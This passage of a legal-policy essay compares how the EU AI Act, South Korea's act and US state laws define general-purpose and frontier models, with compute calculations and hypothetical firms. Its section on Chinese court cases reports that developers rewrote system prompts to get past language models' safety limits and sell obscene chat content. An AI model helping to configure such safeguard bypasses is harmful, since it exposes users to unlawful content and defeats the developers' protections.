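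The other situation is an upgrade that leaves the weights unchanged. A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. If the developer gives an existing model control of a web browser and a payment account, the product can do far more damage even though the weights are the same. Reading the definition literally gives the more sensible result here, because the change could then count as a modification. But large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, so their criteria will probably matter more in practice than the definition.

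The legislature did separate the model from other software when it dealt with harm. "Catastrophic risk" excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software "if the frontier model did not materially contribute". To apply that exclusion, someone must decide how much of a result came from the model. The same question was the main technical dispute in a recent Chinese prosecution.

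### AlienChat and the system prompt

In 2023 two developers, whom the press calls Wang and Li, released AlienChat, an app for talking with AI companions. They built it on language models from abroad that they had not trained. When police detained them in April 2024, the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, according to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). In a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, the authorities classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene.

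In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The court found that they had written and modified system prompts to get past the model's ethical limits. Wang's prompt included a line telling the model to expect explicit sexual content. Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said the prompt was meant to make the companion more responsive, and that foreign models at the time were prone to such output anyway.

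Sun and colleagues' definitions place the system prompts outside the model. They write that these definitions would lead to the same conclusion as the court's, but that claims too much. The definitions identify the parts that Wang and Li controlled, but they can't show whether those parts caused the obscene chats. Testing that would require sending the same messages to the model with and without the prompts and comparing the replies. If the obscene share stayed near 29% without the prompts, the prompts would explain very little.

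Zhou asked the appeal court for an experiment on the link between prompts and output, according to *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), a newspaper report on the portal NetEase (网易). In May 2026, the court heard from an expert it had found itself, mainly about whether large models have obvious defects.

The appeal court gave its final ruling on 3 December 2026. It kept the sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, Beijing News). Prosecutors had originally charged only dissemination. That charge would fit the developers even if the model was the real source of the content, because they offered it to the public. By keeping "producing" in the offence, the court still treated the people who configured the app as makers of what the model wrote.

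A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, explained this reasoning more fully in a similar case, which is also final. Six people had rewritten system prompts to defeat a model's safety limits and charged users for obscene text and images. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that this gave the defendants "substantive control" over the output, according to the Legal Daily (法治日报) report *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

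Both prosecutions used an ordinary obscenity offence that doesn't depend on any definition of "model", and the reported defendants were all people behind the applications. Control over the output is a reasonable test for assigning blame afterwards when one team has configured the whole product. It is harder to use when several companies each control a piece, or when a law must assign testing duties in advance.

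### An agent with three makers

Suppose a software company called Tarn sells an agent that handles job applications. One company's model reads each application and writes a summary. Another company's model reads the summary and decides whom to invite for an interview. Tarn's orchestration software passes messages between the two models and cuts every summary to 100 words to save money.

The summarising model tends to put explanations at the end, such as "the gap in 2023 was maternity leave", and Tarn's software cuts them off when it shortens the summaries. The deciding model then receives a summary with an unexplained gap and rejects the applicant. The combination turns away women returning from maternity leave, even though each part would pass a sensible test by itself. The summaries are accurate, recruiters do ask about unexplained gaps, and shortening text is routine.

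The AI Act does not define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) regard the omission as a deliberate choice to regulate systems whatever their design. In their analysis, an agent is an AI system, and an agent built on another company's general-purpose model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, which may have different providers. Tarn's product contains three regulated objects, two models and a system.

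The provider is whoever puts a system or model on the market or into use under its own name, so the result depends on what Tarn sells. The table assumes that both models meet the Act's test for general-purpose models and that the customer is the Spanish supermarket chain.

| Company | Tarn sells the finished hiring agent | Tarn sells only the orchestration software, and the supermarket assembles the agent for its own use |
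|---|---|---|
| Each model maker | Provider of its own model | Provider of its own model |
| Tarn | Provider of the high-risk system | Supplier of a component |
| Supermarket | Deployer | Provider and deployer of the high-risk system |

In the right-hand column, Tarn may have no AI system, because software that only passes messages contains no model. The Act still requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Most free and open-source components are exempt.

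Either way, the company that puts the agent together is responsible for the fault, although it trained neither model. That is fair in this example, because Tarn could find the problem by running the complete agent on pairs of applications that differ only in a period of maternity leave. This test needs no access to either model's weights. The model makers could hardly have found the problem, because they did not know about the 100-word limit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more generally that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model runs inside a particular agent with particular tools.

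The code of practice closes part of this gap. Under it, providers of the most capable models test them inside larger systems with tools and consider coordination failures with other AI systems. But providers can test only some of the combinations customers will build.

Sun and colleagues don't say whether a system includes the outside tools it uses, such as a website where Tarn's agent looks up applicants. Their definition does include the "configuration" that connects the parts, which suggests that Tarn would be responsible for letting the agent use the website and for what the agent does with the results, but not for how somebody else runs the site.

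### Where analyses of agents disagree

Nannini and colleagues think the Act's existing categories cover agents in principle. They advise a provider to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways its provider cannot trace.

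Gardhouse and colleagues are more doubtful about the categories themselves. They think the Act assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a distinct role. Agents do not fit any of these assumptions well, and requiring providers to disclose information does not fully solve the problem of responsibility being divided among many parties.

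The maternity leave example partly supports each side. The Act makes one company, Tarn, responsible for testing the hiring agent, so its division of roles works. But if the maker of the summarising model updates it and the summaries become longer, Tarn's tests will be out of date. Tarn will still be responsible under the Act's definitions, but it may not know about the update, which it needs to know about to test the agent properly.

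Opinions differ more sharply about general-purpose agents. Suppose Tarn sells a general-purpose office assistant and a recruiter at the supermarket uses it to filter job applications. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety test for agents, argues that somebody must be the provider of a high-risk system here, and that it is Tarn unless its contracts, instructions and marketing consistently rule out such uses. The Commission's draft guidelines support this reading, but DLA Piper thinks the provider's obligations may pass to the user who chose the high-risk use.

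The two positions apply to different facts, so they conflict less than they seem to. If Tarn has not excluded hiring, filtering applications is one of the agent's intended purposes, and the recruiter has not changed them. If Tarn has consistently excluded hiring, the supermarket has given the agent a new purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over as its provider.

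The original provider must then cooperate with the new one. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe the more detailed rule in the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The exclusion that makes the supermarket the provider therefore also frees Tarn from helping it. The supermarket would have to document and test an agent whose inner workings it cannot see, and its only realistic way to comply may be to stop using the agent for hiring.

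## General-purpose AI models in the EU and elsewhere

The American supplier of Dunmore's language model has its own duties under the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have given it none, because it regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, and a model that can write poems, code and rejection letters has no particular purpose. Dunmore would have had to make its whole hiring tool comply, including behaviour that came from training Dunmore had never seen.

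### How model makers came into the Act

At first the member states' governments wanted to confirm this arrangement. A Council draft of November 2021 excluded general-purpose systems as such from the law and treated whoever gave one a regulated purpose as the provider. France took over the Council's presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. The text that ministers approved that December covered any "general purpose AI system", defined as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. If such a system might be used in a high-risk product, its maker too would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later. Dunmore and its supplier would then have shared the work of meeting them.

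However, the supplier could easily avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. As long as it did so in good faith, the duties would fall on Dunmore alone. The definition was also loose enough to count a program that only translates as general-purpose, because many products can use translation.

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the ministers' vote. Parliament was still writing its own version and shifted its attention from systems to models. Its June 2023 text put duties on the maker of any "foundation model", which it defined as a model trained "on broad data at scale", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. (California's law on frontier models later used nearly the same three elements.) Before release, the maker would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would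 also have had to register the model and write documentation for companies such as Dunmore. These duties would have applied whether the model was large or small, sold or free, and the maker could not have excluded them in its instructions. Dunmore would have kept its own duties for the hiring tool.

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish descriptions of what their models can and cannot do, with no penalties at first. They mainly argued that risk arises when somebody applies a model, so the law should regulate applications. France and Germany also had young model makers to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The proposal would have returned almost all the enforceable duties to companies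 like Dunmore.

That argument works for a biased hiring tool, where the harm depends on how an employer uses the model, but it works badly for a model that can help someone build a weapon. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note that a model acquires such capabilities in training and every system built on it inherits them, so examining a single application does not reveal them.

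The negotiators compromised in December 2023. They renamed the category "general-purpose AI model", gave every maker duties on documentation and copyright, and limited the safety duties to a top tier of models "with systemic risk". The three governments got a code of practice, but makers use it to meet binding duties, and it does not replace them. Under this compromise, Dunmore is still the provider of the high-risk system.

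### When a model counts as general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the Act covers a model that shows "significant generality", handles many different tasks competently and can form part of various products. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The article sets no minimum size, but a recital adds that models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) should count if they were trained on a large amount of data.

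The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images from text or video from text. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one:

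C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one billion parameters would need almost 17 trillion tokens of training data to reach the compute threshold. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The Commission accepts that its rule will sometimes misclassify models. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech passes the numerical test, because it outputs text, but is not general-purpose because it performs only one narrow task. A model that turns lyrics into songs is excluded for the same reason. Conversely, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it proves exceptionally versatile.

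The guidelines differ in several ways from the April 2025 draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*:

| Point | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations |
| Outputs that count | Text, images or both | Language as text or speech, images from text, video from text |
| Force of the line | A presumption in both directions, which evidence can rebut | An "indicative criterion" with exceptions |
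| Model trained only on code | An example of a model that might escape | No such example, and "text" includes code |
| Heavy retraining by the same provider | Can create a distinct model | Remains the same model |

The Commission explains the tenfold increase in a footnote. Its earlier examples of models below 10^23 came from academic groups and non-profits that trained them only for research, and it decided these were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

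But the higher line also leaves out some commercial models. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and trained its smallest version, which has about 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which is above the draft's line and just below the final one. Yet the model can translate, summarise and hold a conversation, and it has seven times as many parameters as the recital mentions. The Commission could still treat such a model as an exception. Developers also now train models of this size on far more text, so fewer new ones will fall below the line.

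Dropping the code example was sensible. Coding was a poor illustration of a narrow task, because a model that writes programs can indirectly do whatever those programs do.

The change in the last row affects how much a provider must do. Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the large training run that builds its general abilities counts as part of that model's lifecycle. The provider must keep one set of documents up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing the risks throughout. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. This suggests that a provider could not remove a small distilled copy of its own model from the top tier just by renaming it. The guidelines treat changes by other companies separately, and Dunmore's small adapter would fall far short of making Dunmore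 a model provider.

### Duties that begin only at the top tier

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for companies that build on it and for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, and a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there. These duties help Dunmore understand what it has bought, but they don't require the supplier to find out whether the model is dangerous.

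The safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission, their providers must also:

- notify the Commission of the model
- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
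- protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

A model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has them if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. If Dunmore's supplier plans a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations, it already knows that the model will exceed this threshold. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing, which may be before training is complete.

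The provider may contest the presumption when it notifies, for example with benchmark results showing that the model will be much less capable than the most advanced models. It bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the danger, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of meeting the duties. If the Commission accepts the provider's challenge, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

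### A moving definition with a fixed number

The Commission says that the standard for "high-impact capabilities" rises as the best models improve, but the figure of 10^25 operations stays the same until the Commission changes it. OpenAI's GPT-4, which by outside estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, was among the most advanced models when the legislators chose the number. A company that trained an equally capable model today would have to notify the Commission, but would have a good case for leaving the tier.

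That result makes sense if the purpose is to examine new models whose dangers nobody yet understands, but less sense for dangers already known. If a model from 2023 could help an amateur write malicious software, an equally capable one released now can too, even though better models exist. The number covers too many models by the Act's own definition, but that definition may leave out models that pose the risks that worried the legislators.

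*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which tens of models were expected to cross within months. The Commission had not committed to doing so. EU legislators told it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, so it must keep the number current but has much discretion over when to change it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

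The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may consider benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

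A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office an alert. The Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

Designation by the Commission matters most for efficient models. Suppose a company uses only 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model that matches the leading ones. The model meets the definition of high-impact capabilities, so on a strict reading the company already owes the safety duties. But under the Commission's guidelines, the company has to notify the Commission of a newly trained model only if it crosses the compute threshold, which this one does not. Unless the Commission noticed the model first, the company would have to recognise for itself that the safety duties apply and follow them.

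A test based on capability would close this gap if regulators could agree on how to measure capability. The European Commission (2025) has published external studies on identifying high-impact capabilities and on using a model's reach as a criterion. But LexisNexis reports that the Commission gave further work on the systemic-risk criteria a low priority in 2026.

### Open-source models

A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the documentation for authorities and downstream companies, or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a licence that allows research but forbids commercial use would not qualify. The provider must also publish the model's weights and information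 about its architecture and use, and must not charge for the model.

If Dunmore switched to such a model, it would have the weights but perhaps no manual, and it would still need to show that its hiring tool meets the high-risk requirements. The Act's rule on written agreements with suppliers may help, because its exemption for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council kept that limit when they rewrote the rule in 2026. But Dunmore would probably struggle to enforce the rule against a company that had only posted files online.

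The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. There is a strong case for requiring their providers to test them before release, because a provider can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Other duties are harder to fulfil once the weights are public. A company that runs its model on its own servers can check its records for misuse, but a publisher of open weights learns of an incident only if someone reports it. The Commission can order a recall, but this would also achieve little. Open providers therefore have fewer means of complying than closed ones. Removing the exemption is still easier to defend than keeping it, which would place the lightest duties on the releases that are hardest to reverse.

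### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, test models, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

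The Digital Omnibus left the definition of a general-purpose model and the articles on systemic risk unchanged, including the training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. It removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice valid for everyone. The code covers testing and risk in much more detail than the Act, but as Schwab and colleagues observe, it binds only the companies that sign it. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed, and informal technical talks with providers are the preferred tool.

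The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the safety duties, so a company's tier already affects what the regulator asks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if needed. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute.

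That will take staff, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* finding that the AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people.

### Twenty jurisdictions and five ways of covering a model

Schwab and colleagues studied how places that host no frontier developer regulate general-purpose AI. They chose 20 "middle powers", including the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, and recorded the rules that governments had issued or proposed by 30 July 2026. Seventeen have at least one definition of general-purpose AI or of a recognised subclass such as generative AI, while Peru, South Africa and Switzerland have none.

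The survey distinguishes five ways in which a definition can cover a model, and a definition can combine several. It counts the first two together:

| Route | What decides whether the rule applies | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The model matches a written description | 15 rely on this, on type of output, or on both |
| Type of output | The model produces a certain kind of content | Counted with description |
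| Capability | The model crosses a number, such as a compute threshold | 2: the EU and South Korea |
| Designation | A public authority names the model | 2: the EU and South Korea |
| Context of use | Somebody uses the model in a certain setting | 1: South Korea |

The 15 include France and Germany, which Schwab and colleagues score only on their domestic texts. The AI Act applies directly in both countries, so providers there are also subject to the EU's threshold and designation power. A threshold can therefore decide the matter in four of the 20 places.

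The survey covers 101 laws, guidelines and strategies. Of these, 42 define the technology, but only five of the 42 are binding, so most of the definitions create no duty for anyone. Another 15 binding texts impose duties without defining the class of models. The five binding texts with a definition are the AI Act, South Korea's act and decree, an Australian online safety standard for suppliers of internet services, and a Brazilian resolution on the courts' own use of AI. The Australian and Brazilian texts do not apply to a company merely because it trained a model.

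About half of the 52 definitions in the survey concern models, and just four concern systems in the EU's sense. The rest mix the two or refer loosely to "technology". If Dunmore sold its tool in all 20 jurisdictions, it often could not tell from the definition whether a rule was meant for Dunmore or for its supplier.

Schwab and colleagues concede that they built their framework partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores highest on it. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose duties on providers, but none had passed when the survey closed.

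### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act, which some translations call the Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU, South Korea uses a compute threshold, but it sets the number in a decree that the government can amend. The threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A model above it must also meet conditions on how advanced its technology is and how serious its risks are, whereas the EU
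places a model above its threshold in the systemic-risk tier unless the provider successfully argues against it.

An operator of a system that meets the test must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. These duties resemble those in the EU's top tier. However, the EU's code of practice names catastrophic risks such as loss of control over a model and help with biological weapons, while Schwab and colleagues find that the act does not name any.

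Suppose Dunmore sells its hiring tool in Seoul, and its supplier's model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. The supplier has the full set of safety duties in the EU, unless a challenge succeeds, but none under South Korea's compute test. Dunmore may still have duties in South Korea, because the Korean act also regulates "high-impact" AI by use, and hiring is a listed use. Dunmore, which built the application, would then have the heavier Korean duties.

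If the supplier moves to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, it is less clear who bears the duties under the Korean act. The act applies its threshold to an AI "system" and places the duties on "AI business operators", which include both companies that develop AI and companies that offer products built on it. Dunmore's tool is a system, and the model inside it took more than 10^26 operations to train, so the act, read literally, could make Dunmore responsible for managing the risks of a model it did not train. It is more sensible to read the act as giving the duty to the supplier, because only the supplier can change the training. The EU avoids the problem by attaching the duty to the model and its provider.

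Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether South Korea requires model developers to have their models evaluated. They write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty of this kind, but in their findings they list Article 30 of the Korean act as one. The abstract is more accurate, because operators of high-impact AI are only asked under Article 30 to try to obtain certification in advance.

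The largest fine under the Korean act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. A large developer that ignored the EU's rules would risk a fine at least several hundred times as large.

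## Frontier models and large developers in US state law

California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, as does South Korea. That number has hardly changed since California's first attempt at a law in 2024. Legislators have argued much more about money, and about whether a cheap copy of a powerful model should count. When a company falls outside these definitions, nobody has the duties it would have had, whereas in the EU duties often pass between a provider and a deployer.

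### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have regulated "covered models", a term whose definition changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The spring drafts covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute to perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second test would have covered more models each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. A developer could avoid most duties by making a "positive safety determination" that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), one of these drafts, would have set up a state Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications.

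By the summer the legislature had replaced the performance test with a cost test. The July wording covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars" at the market price of cloud computing (quoted in Orrick, 2024). An August amendment added models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

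Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board could have issued regulations updating which models the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by size and cost, and asked a group of experts for a report on how to regulate frontier models.

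### How SB 53 became narrower

The July 2025 version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Three of them changed who or what the bill covered.

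The first concerned revenue. In July the committee proposed that a large developer must also have annual revenue of at least $100 million, to avoid overburdening start-ups. The September text raised the figure to $500 million but added lighter duties for other frontier developers. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had the full set of duties under the July proposal but has only the lighter ones under the final law. The committee gave no separate reason for the higher figure.

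The second change removed models below the compute threshold. Under the July text, one very large model brought all of a company's foundation models under the rules. The company had to publish a report with each new one and explain in its safety protocol how, if at all, it excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk. The final law covers only models that themselves exceed 10^26 operations. Even the largest developers have no duty to report on their smaller models, though the legislature encourages them to report serious incidents involving these models. Since the July text already let companies exclude models without material catastrophic risk, the amendment mostly spared them from justifying the exclusion.

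The third change removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027, after considering whether a company could tell in advance that it would qualify and whether outsiders could check. Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definition each year and can only recommend changes to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The committee says these may go beyond compute and revenue to a model's capabilities. The legislature would have to pass a new act to adopt them, which is slower than issuing a regulation.

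The loss of the Attorney General's power to update the definition matters less than it seems. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July bill barred the Attorney General from adding less well-resourced developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier, without further legislation. The Attorney General could have kept the compute figure up to date but could not have brought in a small company with a dangerous model.

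### Arguments over the size of the company

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported SB 53. In its letter to the legislature, it argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. It also said that the leading laboratories already published safety policies, and argued that a legal duty would stop competition from pushing them to cut back.

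The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless amended, and wanted it to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They said small companies can build models as dangerous as those of large ones, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The governor's own experts had also cautioned against tests based on the developer, which they thought might miss important companies and catch established firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

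DeepSeek is a poor example for this purpose because the compute test would exclude its R1 system whatever the company earned. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model, which has 37 billion active parameters (those in use for any one token), on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold of 10^26. The worry about established firms is also weak here, because a supermarket chain that merely experiments with AI will not train a general model with that much compute.

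The trade groups were right that revenue has little to do with danger. But if the legislature had fully applied their argument, it would have imposed the full duties on more companies, an unusual result for a business lobby to seek. The groups also asked the legislature to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified.

### New York's move from spending to revenue

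New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its test for a large developer concerned what a company spent on computing, whatever it earned. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined two kinds of "frontier model":

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million
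- a model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Any developer that had trained a model of the first kind already met the spending condition, because the computing for a single such model cost more than $100 million. The condition therefore mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

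The bill's text applied the $5 million figure only to distilled models and set no time limit on the $100 million, but some summaries of this test differ. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, applies the $5 million figure to frontier models in general, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the $100 million as annual spending.

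Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the old article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's. It removed the cost test and the distillation clause, and defined a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. It also dropped the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

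The main argument for the change was consistency. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that differences between the two states' bills had raised concerns that companies operating nationally would face a patchwork of rules. Revenue is also easier to verify than compute cost, which under the old text depended on the developer's own reasonable estimate of market prices. Neither point is evidence that the companies now left out are safe.

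New York kept some differences. A large developer must register with the state and help pay for the office that enforces the law. Accredited universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research. The law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state".

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which uses the same two thresholds and has no distillation clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging among the states. Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

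| Text | Compute line | Money line | Distilled models | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | No separate rule | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; outside audits; no release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 10^26 for at least one model | None, but the committee proposed $100 million in revenue | Covered if a large developer made them | Safety protocol; report with each new foundation model; incident reports |
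| SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the upper tier | Covered only if their own training passes the compute line | Both tiers: short report at release, incident reports. Upper tier: published safety framework, risk assessments |
| RAISE, as passed in 2025 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Covered above $5 million in training cost, if the developer had spent over $100 million in total | Safety protocol; safeguards; incident reports; no release at unreasonable risk |
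| RAISE, as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the upper tier | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus registration for the upper tier |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the upper tier | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but the framework starts in 2028, along with yearly outside audits |

### A laboratory with money but little revenue

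Halden, a hypothetical laboratory with offices in San Francisco and New York, has raised $3 billion from investors. It earned $20 million last year and is training a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

Suppose that each of Halden's processors performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, and rents for $2 an hour. The training run then takes about 208 million processor-hours and costs about $417 million. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have imposed their full duties on Halden.

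Under the three laws that states have adopted, Halden is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has only the lower tier's duties. It must publish a short report when it releases the model, with details such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The report doesn't have to assess what the model could do, and Halden doesn't have to publish one if it keeps the model to itself. Halden must also report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

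It is also unclear what happens if Halden ignores these duties. The penalty provisions in California and New York apply to violations by a "large frontier developer", as does the one in an engrossed (late but not final) version of the Illinois bill. A state might try to use its general laws on unlawful business practices against Halden, but it could not rely on the fines in these provisions.

Protecting start-ups does not currently justify this result. At the prices above, a training run of just 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, and a company that can pay that much can afford to write a safety plan. The case for protecting start-ups will become stronger as computing gets cheaper. If prices fell by four-fifths, the same run would cost about $28 million, and fairly ordinary companies could cross the threshold.

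A cost test would have had the opposite weakness. After such a fall in prices, a company with billions in revenue could train a model with more than 10^26 operations for $28 million, and the original RAISE Act would no longer have treated it as a frontier model. The revenue test keeps such a company in the upper tier. New York could have covered both cases by placing a developer in the upper tier if it met either test.

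The revenue test counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if Halden's model became a success in February 2027 and earned $900 million by December, Halden would stay in the lower tier until January 2028. The test also adds the revenue of affiliates, which New York and Illinois define by control. Halden would therefore enter the upper tier if a large cloud company bought a controlling stake, but not if the company invested several billion dollars without gaining control.

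### A distilled copy under New York's two texts

Orrin, another hypothetical company, has billions in revenue and a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations. An engineer distils it into a much smaller one, training 40 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^24 operations

That is about a twentieth of the compute threshold and costs about $6.7 million at Halden's prices. This example assumes that the small model can do nearly everything the large one can, including giving expert help with a biological weapon.

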